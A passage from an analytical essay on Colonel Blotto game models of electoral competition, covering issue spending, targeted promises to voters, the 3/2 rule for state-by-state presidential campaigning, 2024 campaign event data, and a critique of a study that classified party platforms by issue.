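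The parties' best strategies in this range are much harder to work out than under a count objective, because a party's chance of winning a majority depends on how its rival combines spending amounts across issues, not only on the marginal distribution of spending on each issue. Paarporn and Marden note that researchers have found explicit equilibrium strategies only for three battlefields.

It isn't obvious that an equilibrium exists, since a tiny change in spending can break a tie and swing the whole election. Barelli, Govindan and Wilson (2013), in *Competition for a Majority*, construct a tie-breaking rule under which one does, even when budgets are unequal and battlefields differ in weight. Their argument relies on the fact that a party can usually escape an unfavourable tie by moving a little money. Under any other tie-breaking rule, the chance of winning that each party can guarantee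 itself is the same as under this one, and each party has strategies that come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing it. If all battlefields count equally, there is also an equilibrium in which ties have zero probability. The only earlier result for majority rule, by Duggan, required equal budgets and equally weighted battlefields. *Competition for a Majority* proves that an equilibrium exists, but not how a campaign should divide its money.

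### Head starts

So far, neither party has had an advantage on any issue before the campaign begins. Morales and Thraves (2020), in *On the Resource Allocation for Political Campaigns*, add such advantages to the lottery rule by treating each one as money the party has already spent. They apply this to regions of a country, but the calculation is the same for issues.

Suppose the party with 60 units has a head start worth 7 on the environment, giving it 67 effective units, or 9.6 per issue. Since 7 of these are already on the environment, it spends only 2.6 there and 9.6 on each of the other issues. The stronger party doesn't change its spending. With larger head starts, the weaker party would like to move some of its advantage elsewhere but can't, and eventually the stronger party stops spending on the issue too.

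| Weaker party's head start on the environment | Weaker party's spending there | Its spending on each other issue | Stronger party's spending there | Its spending on each other issue | Weaker party's expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 3.2 |
| 80 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 16.7 | 3.25 |

A party that is strong on an issue therefore talks about it less. This prediction is awkward if the head start represents a good reputation on the issue, because we might expect a party to campaign on its strengths. The model rules that out because it assumes that talking about an issue, such as the environment, can't make it more important to voters.

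Where candidates spend also depends on their objective. In Morales and Thraves's numerical examples, strong prior leanings lead candidates who want the most votes nationwide to shift spending towards large regions where they are behind. Under an electoral college, where a candidate needs a majority of the states' votes, the same leanings lead both candidates to shift spending towards closely balanced states.

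*Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* (Vu and Loiseau, 2021) studies head starts under the auction rule. If a head start exceeds the rival's entire budget, neither party spends anything on that battlefield. A smaller head start has a drawback if it comes out of a party's own budget, because the rival can see it. In one computer experiment, two players with 10 units each compete for three battlefields worth 1 each and one worth 5. One player commits part of its budget in advance, and the more it commits, the less it expects to win. If it has to commit a lot, it does better to secure the large battlefield than to spread the commitment evenly, and it then spends less of its remaining budget there.

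### Which version suits a contest over issues?

The lottery rule with a count objective seems the best fit. A party that spends slightly less than its rival on health care will still convince many voters that it has the better policy. The fraction *x*/(*x* + *y*) can also stand for the share of voters it convinces, with no element of chance. If each voter weighs the issues by salience, as in the formula of Shaki and colleagues, a party's expected vote is found by multiplying its share on each issue by that issue's salience and adding the results. Friedman's problem is to maximise this sum. The majority objective requires the much stronger assumption that the party ahead on most issues wins the election.

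This version predicts complete issue convergence, with both parties campaigning on the same issues in the same proportions and the richer one spending more on each. A party would not be harmed if its rival could forecast its campaign. Under the auction rule, the parties' priorities should instead look erratic, and the poorer party should skip some issues in each campaign. Laboratory players do behave differently under the two rules, according to *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009).

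A small difference in the odds can change which prediction holds. In the seven-issue example, if a party that outspends its rival by 100 to 60 on an issue wins it 67 per cent of the time, both parties should spread their money evenly and can announce this in advance. If it wins 69 per cent of the time, the even spread is no longer an equilibrium, and each party has to make its spending unpredictable.

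## What did the models that treat voters as battlefields show?

In the best-developed electoral version of the game, the battlefields are individual voters and the parties compete with promises of money. Myerson (1993), in *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems*, used it to study whether candidates have a reason to favour some voters over other, identical voters. The winner will hand out a budget worth one unit per voter. Each candidate chooses a probability distribution of non-negative offers with an average of 1, and draws each voter's offer from it independently. Each voter backs the candidate who offers them the most. With two candidates, this is the General Lotto game with equal budgets, played on a very large number of battlefields.

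### Two candidates

A candidate who promises every voter exactly 1 can lose 99 per cent of the vote to a rival who promises nothing to one voter in a hundred and 1.01 to each of the others. Lizzeri and Persico (2002) point out in *The Provision of Public Goods Under Alternative Electoral Incentives* that a rival can beat any fixed list of promises in the same way.

The equilibrium is again the equal-budget solution, with offers uniform between 0 and 2, twice the average offer of 1. An offer of $x$ in that range wins a voter with probability $x/2$, so offers that average 1 can't win more than half of the votes. Boyer, Konrad and Roberson (2017), in *Targeted Campaign Competition, Loyal Voters, and Supermajorities*, note that this equilibrium is unique and is the same whether candidates want as many votes as possible or only a majority.

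A tenth of the voters therefore get a promise of less than 0.2, and another tenth get more than 1.8, although the two groups differ only by chance. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one person gets nearly everything. It is 1/3 for one candidate's promises.

This inequality depends on the auction rule. Lizzeri and Persico contrast that rule with models of probabilistic voting, in which a larger promise gradually raises a candidate's support in a group. Under the lottery rule, two candidates would spread their budgets evenly over identical voters. *A Theory of Non Democratic Redistribution and Public Good Provision* describes the voting literature as split over whether competition leads politicians to treat identical citizens unequally. The models disagree partly because they differ in how sharply voters respond to small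 differences.

### More candidates, narrower appeals

With *K* candidates in a plurality election, an offer wins a voter only if it beats all *K* − 1 others. If every rival draws from a distribution $F$, an offer of $x$ does so with probability $F(x)^{K-1}$. A candidate is willing to vary the offers only if this probability rises in proportion to $x$, so $F(x)^{K-1}=cx$ for some constant $c$. Since offers average 1, the candidate's expected vote share is $c$, and among *K* identical candidates that share has to be 1/*K*. This gives

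$$F(x)=\left(\frac{x}{K}\right)^{1/(K-1)},\qquad 0\le x\le K,$$

and a Gini coefficient of $(K-1)/(K+1)$.

| Candidates | Largest promise | Median promise | Share of promises below the average | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 58% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.31 | 67% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.02 | 77% | 0.82 |

Under plurality voting, a candidate gains a vote only by being that voter's first choice. In a field of five, an offer that beats three rivals' offers but loses to the fourth's wins no vote, so candidates do better to neglect most voters and promise a lot to a few. Myerson's (1999) lecture *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* connects this to a threshold that the political scientist Gary Cox worked out, the size of the largest bloc of voters whose wishes every candidate can safely ignore. Under plurality voting with *K* serious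 candidates, the threshold is 1/*K*, so if there are five, a bloc of just over a fifth is worth courting. Under approval voting, where voters may support as many candidates as they like, the threshold is one half regardless of the number of candidates.

The lecture applies this to Brazil, where candidates on the same party list compete with each other for personal votes. Barry Ames had reported that each candidate builds a narrow base of support and pays little attention to the party's other voters, as expected when the threshold is low. Myerson's 1993 paper found a related problem in multi-seat elections, where the voting rules that can guarantee representation for minorities also produced the most unequal promises.

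In Myerson's model, candidates make the same promises under plurality voting and proportional representation, but *Distributive consequences of plurality voting versus proportional representation* (Giertz 2026) shows that the resulting incomes differ. For any given number of parties, incomes are more unequal under plurality voting, and adding parties also increases inequality faster under plurality voting. If we assume that a proportional legislature gives each voter the average of what the parties promised, a voter neglected by one party may still do well from another. With two parties, the Gini coefficient of incomes would then be 0.23, compared with 0.33 under plurality voting.

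But plurality voting tends to leave only two serious parties (Duverger's law). Giertz finds that a proportional system with more than five parties is slightly more unequal than two-party plurality voting. Genicot, Bouton and Castanheira (2019) use a different model, in which localities differ from one another, and also find that majoritarian elections can lead parties to allocate resources more equally, depending on where voters live. Neither electoral system seems to be more equal in general.

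### An exact budget and a finite electorate

Independent draws satisfy a budget only on average. In *Distributive politics* (2000, published in a journal in 2002), Laslier and Picard required the promises to add up exactly. Two parties each propose a way to divide one euro among *n* voters, and each tries to maximise its lead in votes. This is Borel's original game with equal budgets and voters in place of the points to defend.

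Laslier and Picard first tried to narrow down the proposals without randomising. The usual test in voting theory discards a proposal if another one beats it and also does at least as well against everything else. Here that test discards practically nothing, but a slightly weaker one is much more useful. Suppose a party offers five voters 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 cents. The average share is 20 cents, and the first voter gets more than twice that. Cutting her share to 40 cents frees 10 cents, enough to offer the others 22.5, 12.5, 12.5 and 12.5. The new proposal beats the old one by four votes to one. It also does at least as well against any rival who keeps every offer below 40 cents, since either 40 or 50 would win the first voter. Laslier and Picard prove that no optimal strategy gives anyone more than twice the average share.

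To measure inequality, they used the dome-and-polygon method that Gross and Wagner described. With a large electorate, the Gini coefficient of the resulting proposals averages 1/π, or about 0.32. On average, the poorest fifth of voters get 5.3 per cent of the euro, the poorest half get 25 per cent, and the richest fifth get 34.7 per cent. In Myerson's two-candidate equilibrium, the corresponding figures are 4, 25 and 36 per cent.

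The two papers therefore agree closely on the numbers but interpret them very differently. Myerson emphasises the incentive to favour small groups, while Laslier and Picard conclude that the parties' proposals are "not far from the egalitarian one". Much of the difference comes from their benchmarks. A Gini coefficient of a third is substantial compared with equal division, the obvious standard of fairness. Laslier and Picard also consider how bad the results of majority rule might be in this setting, where a series of near-unanimous votes can lead from almost any division to almost any other.

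The models differ more in how the promises to different voters are related. In Myerson's model, one voter's offer gives no information about another's, whereas under the dome recipe two voters' shares are enough to work out all the others. The dome recipe also makes extreme offers rarer. The largest gap between any voter's share and the average tends to about 79 per cent of the average share, compared with almost 100 per cent under independent draws.

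Laslier's *How two-party competition treats minorities* (2002) divides the electorate into groups of unequal size and finds that parties treat all voters the same way as long as no group is a majority on its own. A small group has few votes to give, but it is also cheap to court. Promising ten euros a head to a group of 20 voters costs half as much as promising it to 40, and can win half as many votes. With groups of 45, 35 and 20 per cent, a member of the smallest group can therefore expect as much as anyone else. If one group has 51 per cent, both parties should promise it everything, just as both should put their whole budget on an issue that outweighs all the others together.

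### Public goods, loyal voters and costly campaigns

Lizzeri and Persico let each candidate choose between handing out money and spending the entire budget, equal to 1 per voter, on a public good worth *G* to every voter. The good is efficient whenever *G* exceeds 1, but a candidate who promises it can still lose. If *G* is 1.5, a rival can take all the money from just over a third of the voters and promise each of the others slightly more than 1.5. At 1.75, the rival can still win almost four sevenths of the vote. Both candidates always promise the good only when *G* exceeds 2, because the budget is then too small to offer a majority more than the good is worth to them. Between 1 and 2 they randomise, so voters sometimes don't get a policy that all of them would prefer to an equal division of the money.

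How often this happens depends on the electoral system. As *G* rises, targeted money wins fewer voters, which makes it less attractive to a rival who wants as many votes as possible, but not to one who only needs a majority. Proportional systems are therefore more efficient when the public good is very valuable, and winner-take-all systems when it is only slightly better than money. An electoral college makes the problem worse, because a rival can win with half of the voters in half of the districts, or a quarter of the electorate. The rival could then promise almost 4 units to each of them, so even a public good worth three times its cost might lose. Additional candidates have a similar effect. Myerson's 1999 lecture shows that under plurality voting all *K* candidates will promise the good only if it is worth more than *K*.

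Roberson (2006), in *Pork-barrel politics, discriminatory policies and fiscal federalism*, extends Laslier and Picard's model to local projects, which benefit everyone in one district. Parties that must treat all districts and taxpayers alike carry out every worthwhile project. If they can target the projects or the taxes, they forgo some worthwhile projects. But the loss shrinks as they gain more ways to discriminate, at least for projects up to one and a half times as efficient as cash.

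*Electoral Poaching and Party Identification* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2008) examines how party loyalty changes which voters are worth courting. Suppose half of the voters lean towards party A and half towards party B, and each will support the other party only if its offer is more than 1 unit better. An offer of 1 unit or less then never wins over the other party's supporters. In one equilibrium, A promises nothing to a third of B's supporters and between 1 and 3 units to each of the others. It promises B's supporters 1.33 units on average and its own 0.67, because its own are easier to keep. B does the same with the roles reversed, and each party keeps five ninths of its own supporters.

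Boyer and colleagues replace promises with campaign effort, which candidates pay for whether they win or lose, and let them choose their total budgets. Candidates who maximise their vote share both choose the same fixed budget and split the vote evenly. Candidates who want a majority randomise their budgets, so one almost always outspends the other and wins by more than a bare majority. With budgets of 100 and 60, for example, the vote would split 70 to 30. This could explain large majorities in systems that don't reward them. Under either objective, two evenly matched candidates together spend, on average, as much as the office is worth to them. If one has a larger number of loyal voters, whom the rival's campaigning cannot win over, the two still spend equal amounts on average, but the favoured candidate does better. Total spending is then lower under the majority objective, which discourages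 the weaker candidate more.

### From voters to issues

All of these models except the last treat a platform as a sum of money that a party can divide as it likes among chosen people. The promises bind the winner, and a voter cares only about what she would get, not what others would get. A party can't take a position on abortion or on a war. The public good comes closest to policy content, but everyone values it equally, so voters have nothing to disagree about. The assumption that parties can target individuals is less of a problem. Lizzeri and Persico argue that candidates don't need to reach individuals as long as they can distinguish many groups, for instance by age, region or profession.

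If we replace voters with issues and money with campaign effort, the results that depend only on the budget and the auction rule still hold. Suppose two parties have equal budgets, there are seven equally valuable issues, and each party tries to win as many issues as possible. Neither should ever put more than two sevenths of its effort into one issue, so a party that devoted 60 per cent of its campaign to two issues would contradict the model. With the dome recipe, a party would spend an average of 48 per cent of its effort on the two issues it stresses most. Laslier's result becomes the familiar one that parties spend on each issue in proportion to its value.

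The poaching example also applies to issues, at least roughly, if we treat loyalty as a party's good reputation on an issue. Each party would then give up on some of its rival's strong issues and campaign hard on the rest of them, while spending less on its own strong issues. This resembles the earlier finding that parties spend less where they have a head start.

Results that rely on a very large number of battlefields are less likely to hold when the battlefields are policy issues. The count and majority objectives lead to the same promises in Myerson's model because luck averages out over millions of voters, which it doesn't do over seven issues. Two parties with equal budgets can't split seven issues evenly, so a lopsided result on issues doesn't need the explanation that Boyer and colleagues give for large majorities. A mixed strategy is also easier to interpret with a large electorate,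 as the actual spread of promises across voters, while a campaign over seven issues is a single draw from that strategy. Myerson's formula for *K* candidates would imply that parties concentrate their effort more as the number of parties grows, but it assumes a budget that parties have to meet only on average.

The conclusions about fairness don't apply when the battlefields are issues. A Gini coefficient of 1/3 among voters means that some people get much more than others for no good reason, whereas among issues it means only that a party talks about some more than others. This isn't unfair, because a party has no obligation to give crime as much attention as housing.

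Voters are also more separate from one another than issues are. In Myerson's model, a promise to a pensioner has no effect on how a student votes. But the same voter hears a party's promises on both taxes and health care, and may doubt a promise of better hospitals from a party that campaigns mainly on tax cuts. Priming also has no counterpart when voters are the battlefields, because a promise can't change how many votes a voter has.

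## How well does the game describe campaigns fought state by state?

A U.S. presidential race has the basic structure of a Blotto game. The fifty states and Washington, D.C., share 538 electoral votes, and a candidate needs 270 to win. Every state except Maine and Nebraska gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the most votes there. Researchers have records of where candidates travelled and advertised, so they can compare the theory with real campaigns.

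### The 3/2 rule

Brams and Davis (1974), in *The 3/2's Rule in Presidential Campaigning*, predicted that candidates would spend in each state roughly in proportion to its electoral votes raised to the power 3/2. Their model applies the lottery rule to voters instead of states. Each uncommitted voter independently backs a candidate with a probability equal to that candidate's share of the spending in the state. Committed voters split evenly, so whoever wins most of the uncommitted voters takes the state. The two candidates have equal budgets, match each other's spending in every state, and try to maximize their expected electoral votes.

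Suppose state *i* has $v_i$ electoral votes and $n_i$ uncommitted voters, and each candidate spends $x_i$ there. One more unit from candidate A raises each uncommitted voter's probability of backing A by about $1/(4x_i)$, which is worth $n_i/(4x_i)$ votes on average. But chance alone moves the count by about $\sqrt{n_i}/2$ in either direction. Relative to this random variation, the extra votes matter more in a larger state, by a factor that grows with $\sqrt{n_i}$. The extra unit raises A's chance of winning the state by $\sqrt{2n_i/\pi}\,/(4x_i)$. In equilibrium, the expected gain in electoral votes must be the same everywhere:

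$$v_i\,\sqrt{\frac{2n_i}{\pi}}\,\frac{1}{4x_i}=\lambda\quad\text{for every state, so}\quad x_i\propto v_i\sqrt{n_i}\propto v_i^{3/2}.$$

The last step assumes that the number of uncommitted voters is proportional to electoral votes.

Texas now has 40 electoral votes and New Hampshire has 4. A candidate who spends $1 million in New Hampshire should spend $10 million in Texas under Friedman's proportional solution, or $31.6 million under the 3/2 rule. Brams and Davis concluded that the Electoral College makes voters in the largest states up to three times as attractive to campaigns as voters in the smallest.

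They compared the 3/2 rule with the appearances of presidential and vice-presidential candidates in 1960, 1964, 1968 and 1972, and reported that it explained them quite well. The exception was George Wallace's third-party campaign in 1968, which fitted a proportional rule slightly better (a correlation of 0.87, against 0.84 for the 3/2 rule). Neither correlation means much, because Wallace and his running mate skipped nearly a third of the states.

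Bartels (1985), in *Resource Allocation In a Presidential Campaign*, estimated the exponent from the records of Jimmy Carter's 1976 campaign. An exponent of 1 would mean spending in proportion to electoral votes. He found 1.64 for campaign trips and 1.70 for television and radio advertising. Carter spent $1.12 million on advertising in California and $18,000 in Vermont, a ratio of 62. With 45 electoral votes against 3, the 3/2 rule predicts 58. Bartels notes that the Banzhaf index, which gives the right shares for equal budgets under a majority objective, corresponds to an exponent of about 1.72, which is closer to his estimates than 3/2 is.

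Money and staff for Carter's state organisations were much less concentrated, with exponents of 1.20 and 1.13. Bartels argues that campaigns use these resources partly to keep supporters happy. Even advertising sometimes has other purposes. Gerald Ford's strategists had given up on black voters in 1976, but bought a few spots on black radio stations so that reporters couldn't say the campaign had written them off.

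### A steep contest between states

Although each voter in the model follows the lottery rule, the contest for a whole state is much closer to the auction rule. With 10,000 uncommitted voters, a candidate who outspends the rival by 1 per cent wins the state 69 per cent of the time, and one who outspends by 5 per cent wins it 99 per cent of the time. When spending is nearly equal, the contest behaves like the earlier section's power rule with an exponent of about 80. The even spread over seven issues stopped being an equilibrium at an exponent of about 1.5, so we should not expect an even spread to be an equilibrium here either.

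Brams and Davis acknowledged that their solution is stable only against small deviations. In *Rejoinder to “Comment” by S. J. Brams and M. D. Davis* (1975), their critics Colantoni, Levesque and Ordeshook showed how small these must be. They considered a candidate who increases spending in Missouri by 1 per cent and takes the money from Vermont. Missouri then had 12 electoral votes and Vermont 3, so this cuts spending in Vermont by 8 per cent. If Missouri has 4,000 uncommitted voters and Vermont 1,000, the candidate gains about 1.5 electoral votes in Missouri on average and loses only 1.2 in Vermont. The loss is limited because the candidate had only an even chance of winning Vermont before moving the money.

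The budgets must also be almost identical. If every state has about 10,000 uncommitted voters, the 3/2 solution is stable against even small deviations only when one budget is between 0.9998 and 1.0002 times the other. Two candidates with about $100 million each would need budgets within about $20,000 of each other.

### Size or closeness?

Large states might attract candidates because they are large, or because their races tend to be close. In *Campaign Resource Allocations Under the Electoral College*, Colantoni, Levesque and Ordeshook (1975) concluded that closeness accounts for much of the apparent support for the 3/2 rule. After they controlled for each state's margin of victory, candidates still favoured large states in the competitive elections of 1960 and 1968, but less strongly. One weakness of this test is that it uses the final margin, because they had no measure of how close each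 state looked before the campaign.

Colantoni and colleagues offered two explanations for the remaining bias towards large states. A small state's proportional share may be less than one visit, so the candidate skips it and has more time for large states. Small states can also lose out each time candidates replan during the campaign. When Colantoni and colleagues considered only the states that a candidate visited, and analysed the first five weeks and last three weeks separately, nearly all the exponents fell between 0.76 and 1.22, which is close to a proportional rule. However, they described an assumption behind the calculation as tenuous.

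Brams and Davis replied that their own model predicts closer results in larger states, so closeness is not a rival explanation. If voters decide independently, quadrupling a state's electorate halves its typical margin in percentage terms. Colantoni and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that almost any simple probability model implies the same. The size of the margins is a harder test. In a state with a million voters, half of them uncommitted, the 3/2 model implies a typical margin of about 0.07 percentage points, but the actual margin in most states was at least 5 points.

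That seems to me the most damaging objection to the rule.

The square root in the derivation comes entirely from the assumption that voters decide independently. Real voters in a state respond to the same news and economy, so their votes tend to shift together. A one-point gain is then about as likely to change the result in a large state as in a small one, and the extra half power disappears.

Bartels's figures suggest that some bias towards large states remained in 1976. With controls for closeness and several other factors, his exponents fell to 1.30 for trips and 1.45 for advertising.

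### The chance of being decisive

In David Strömberg's model, voters' opinions can shift together. Candidates divide their resources among the states to maximise their chance of winning the election (*How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy*, Strömberg, 2008). In an early version of the paper, *The Electoral College and Presidential Resource Allocation* (Strömberg, 2001), each candidate has a fixed number of campaign days and plans without knowing how far opinion will swing before election day, either nationally or within each state.

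In equilibrium, both candidates choose the same allocation. If the benefit of extra days in a state diminishes at a particular rate (utility is logarithmic), the share of days spent in state *s* is

$$\frac{d_s}{\sum_k d_k}=\frac{Q_s}{\sum_k Q_k},$$

where $Q_s$ is roughly proportional to the chance that the state decides the Electoral College and is also nearly tied. Strömberg checked this interpretation by simulating each election a million times. On the polls of September 2000, the leading states were Florida, Michigan, Pennsylvania, California and Ohio. Each had a 2.2 to 3.4 per cent chance of being decisive with a margin below two points.

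$Q_s$ is roughly proportional to electoral votes, not to their 3/2 power, but it falls quickly as a state becomes less balanced. Under the draft's estimates of uncertainty and an even national race, a state expected to split 55–45 deserves about 30 per cent as much effort per electoral vote as an evenly balanced one, and a state expected to split 60–40 deserves about 1 per cent as much. At that last rate, California's 54 electoral votes would together attract less effort than a single electoral vote in an evenly balanced state.

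The best states to target change if one party is far ahead nationally. If Republicans lead 60–40 nationally, both candidates should concentrate on states where Republicans lead by about 55–45. Those states are more likely to be close if the national race tightens enough for the outcome to be in doubt.

The 2008 paper reports a correlation of 0.9 between predicted and actual visits in both 2000 and 2004. Part of this simply reflects the fact that large states get more visits. The draft therefore also compares visits per electoral vote:

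| Election | Correlation for visits | Correlation for visits per electoral vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 1992 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 1996 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 2000 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The model works very well for 2000 but poorly for 1988 and 1996. Strömberg suggests that candidates in lopsided races may have aims other than maximising their chance of winning, and may find it harder to identify the decisive states.

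Strömberg (2024), in *The Electoral College*, uses the same kind of model to explain why campaigns have narrowed to fewer states. California and New York received 12 and 10 per cent of candidate visits in 1976, and none in 2020. He attributes the change to growing political differences between states and to better polling, which lets campaigns identify safe states earlier. Giving each state electoral votes in exact proportion to its voters would hardly change the inequality in visits, because the winner-take-all rule is its main cause.

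### Three states in 2004

The 2004 race between George W. Bush and John Kerry drew explicit comparisons with military strategy. *In Play* (Merolla, Munger and Tofias, 2005), a commentary on the campaign, opens with a Democratic strategist's description of Bush "marching straight up the Mississippi". It also quotes a press report that counted 21 states as in play.

An article in Slate used game theory to work out where Bush and Kerry should make their last campaign visits. In its example, Kerry is sure to win Pennsylvania, so Bush must win both Florida and Ohio. Bush has a 70 per cent chance in Florida and a 30 per cent chance in Ohio, and a visit by either candidate raises his chance of winning that state by ten percentage points.

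| | Kerry visits Florida | Kerry visits Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| **Bush visits Florida** | 21% | 16% |
| **Bush visits Ohio** | 24% | 21% |

The table gives Bush's chance of winning the election. Each candidate does better campaigning in Ohio whatever the other does, so neither has any reason to keep his plan secret. Ten extra points in Ohio are worth more to Bush than ten in Florida because he needs both states and is likely to win Florida.

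If Bush instead has an even chance in both states, he wants to visit the same state as Kerry, while Kerry wants to visit a different one, so each should toss a coin. The article describes the contest for two out of three equally balanced states as a Colonel Blotto game, in which the candidates again need to randomise. But if Bush's chances in the three states are 80, 60 and 20 per cent, both candidates should go to the state where his chance is 60 per cent. Head starts can remove the need to randomise, even when the candidates have equal resources.

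### Voters who influence one another

All these models link campaign effort directly to votes. Jerome (2025), in *Combining Blotto Networks and Voter Models to Simulate Voter Behavior*, adds a step in which voters influence their neighbours. Each district is a network of red and blue voters, and two players repeatedly divide resources among the districts. A voter changes colour if enough neighbours have the other colour, and the required share rises over time to represent opinions hardening before an election. In each district, the player who commits more resources gets a boost, which makes neighbours of that player's colour count for more. (The printed formula for this multiplier always gives a number below 1, however, so taken literally it would reduce the winner's influence.)

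Winning the Blotto contest in a district doesn't guarantee winning its voters. Jerome generated 2,000 networks of 300 voters to see which ones settled on a single colour. When one colour began with more than 55 per cent of the voters, the network consistently settled on it, much like a safe state. Among more balanced networks, those with tightly knit clusters took longest to settle. The colour held by most of the ten best-connected voters prevailed 74 per cent of the time.

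Jerome also tested four spending strategies. One concentrated on districts likely to settle quickly, and it beat or tied with random spending. An opponent who knew this strategy could win the districts it neglected. Jerome found no effective general strategy, and the simulation uses no data from real campaigns, so it mainly shows how a better-funded campaign could still fail to win a district.

### Where the 2024 campaign went

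The electoral reform group FairVote counted 261 presidential campaign events between the party conventions and election day in 2024 (Otis, *Presidential campaign events in 2024*, 2024). Seven states hosted 94 per cent of them, and 32 states had none. According to NHPR's *More than $10 billion has been spent on ads in the 2024 election* (2024), almost four out of every five dollars spent on presidential advertising went to the same seven states.

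National Popular Vote's *Almost All (94%) of 2024 Presidential Campaign was Concentrated on 7 States* lists the electoral votes of each state. It uses FairVote's data but counts 262 events. The last two columns below show how a proportional rule and the 3/2 rule would each have divided the 246 events in the seven states.

| State | Electoral votes | Actual events | Proportional rule | 3/2 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
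| Pennsylvania | 19 | 62 | 50 | 58 |
| Michigan | 15 | 45 | 40 | 41 |
| North Carolina | 16 | 40 | 42 | 45 |
| Wisconsin | 10 | 37 | 26 | 22 |
| Georgia | 16 | 27 | 42 | 45 |
| Arizona | 11 | 20 | 29 | 26 |
| Nevada | 6 | 15 | 16 | 10 |

Neither rule is clearly more accurate. The 3/2 rule predicts Pennsylvania better and the proportional rule predicts Wisconsin better, but both predict far too many events in Georgia. Advertising followed a different pattern from events. WUSF's *Almost $11 billion has been spent on political ads this cycle* (2024) reports $321 million in ad spending on the presidential race in Georgia and $253 million in Wisconsin, although Wisconsin had ten more events.

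Both rules fail badly when applied to the whole country. The proportional rule would have put 26 of the 262 events in California and the 3/2 rule would have put 47 there, but California had one.

Head starts explain which states the candidates ignored. Florida's electoral votes barely changed between 2020 and 2024, but NHPR reports that general-election advertising there fell from $371 million to $4 million. Ohio had 73 events in 2012 and none in 2024, according to National Popular Vote. A model based only on the size of the prize can't account for such changes. In the auction version with head starts, neither party spends anything where one side's lead is too large to overcome. Strömberg's model gives almost the same result without requiring certainty.

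The lottery rule fits the parties' behaviour within the seven states better than the auction rule does. By NHPR's figures, Democrats and their allies spent $1.6 billion on advertising from early March and Republicans spent $956 million, almost exactly the ratio of 100 to 60 in the earlier example. Under the auction rule with a count objective, the poorer party would skip nearly three of the seven states on average, but Republicans advertised in all seven. Each party put roughly a quarter of its advertising money into Pennsylvania.

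The parties were more evenly matched on broadcast television. Ridout, Fowler and Franz (2025), in *Understanding the Message(s)*, counted 482,000 advertisements for Kamala Harris and 480,000 for Donald Trump from 22 July onwards, with similar numbers in most media markets. Such close matching would be surprising if each side had chosen its spending at random, so it is good evidence against hidden, simultaneous randomising. It is weaker evidence for the lottery rule, because campaigns can also observe and answer each other's advertising, which the basic Blotto game doesn't allow.

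The results fit neither rule in its simplest form. Democrats outspent Republicans in all seven states, so they would have won them all under the auction rule without head starts, but Trump won all seven. Under the lottery rule, a party outspent 100 to 60 in every state would win all seven only about once in a thousand elections if the states were independent. A national swing makes such a sweep much more likely, which is another reason to prefer Strömberg's model.

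### A fixed prize and a declared winner

Researchers can run these tests because they know what each state is worth and who won it. Pennsylvania, for example, had 19 electoral votes throughout the 2024 campaign, and Trump won them. No one declares a winner on an issue such as health care, so researchers have to rely on surveys that ask which party voters prefer on it.

Spending is also easier to assign to places than to issues. A local television advertisement airs in a particular media market, but it may mention taxes, abortion and crime. A researcher who treats issues as battlefields has to decide how to divide the advertisement's cost among them.

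The most important difference is priming, since no amount of campaigning in Pennsylvania can change the number of electoral votes at stake there.

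## How has the game been applied to policy issues?

A researcher who treats issues as the battlefields has to measure how much effort each party puts into an issue and decide which party won it. Yamshchikov and Rezagholi did both using the platforms that American parties publish before each presidential election. They measured a party's effort on an issue by the share of its platform devoted to that issue, and counted the party with the larger share as the winner.

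Yamshchikov and Rezagholi took their data from the Manifesto corpus, a collection of party programmes in which annotators have put each sentence, or part of a sentence, into one of seven categories. The annotated American platforms cover only 2004 to 2012, but plain text goes back to 1960. To label the older sentences, they trained seven classifiers, one for each category, on annotated programmes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Each classifier is a small neural network that predicts whether a sentence belongs to its category.

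| Category | Examples | Classifier's accuracy on test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | military issues, internationalism | 69.3% |
| Freedom and law | human rights, the constitution | 70.1% |
| Government | corruption, administrative efficiency | 70.5% |
| Economic policy | growth, infrastructure | 71.4% |
| Social policy | welfare, education | 72.1% |
| Cultural policy | traditional morality, multiculturalism | 69.8% |
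| Target groups | farmers, the middle class, minorities | 69.3% |

Some of the results match familiar history. Democrats began to pay steadily more attention to social policy in the 1980s, and Republican attention to government jumped in 1976, after Watergate.

Yamshchikov and Rezagholi then gave each party one point for every issue on which it had the larger share. The score was 4:3 or 3:4 in most elections, and the party with the higher score usually won the presidency. They name Nixon in 1972, Reagan in 1984 and Clinton in 1992 as winners with a clearer lead of 5:2. (They call 1972 Nixon's first victory, but he first won in 1968.) They conclude that the data support the idea that political debate follows a form of the Blotto game.

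### Would chance give the same scores?

Chance also produces close scores, so they are not evidence for the game. If seven coin flips decided the seven issues, the score would be 4:3 or 3:4 in 55 per cent of elections. Platforms should produce close scores even more often, because each party's shares add up to 100 per cent. A party that gives more space than its rival to some issues must give less to others, so nobody can win 7:0. If the differences between the parties' shares varied at random, following the same bell curve on every issue but adding up to zero, the score would be 4:3 or 3:4 about 82 per cent of the time and 5:2 or 2:5 about 18 per cent.

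If the series ends in 2012, the last year of annotated American data, it covers 14 elections. Two or three of them would then have scores of 5:2 or 2:5 by chance, and Yamshchikov and Rezagholi name three.

The link between scores and election results would be more interesting, but the paper doesn't report how many winners the scores correctly predicted. "Most" could mean 8 out of 14, and guessing by coin flip would do at least that well 40 per cent of the time. The scores would have to be right in at least 11 of the 14 elections for the probability of doing as well by luck to fall below 5 per cent.

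Classifier errors make the scores even less reliable. Suppose cultural policy takes up 10 per cent of one platform and 20 per cent of the other, and the classifier correctly labels 70 per cent of sentences, both those about culture and those about other subjects. It would label 34 per cent of the first platform and 38 per cent of the second as cultural policy, so the ten-point difference would shrink to four points.

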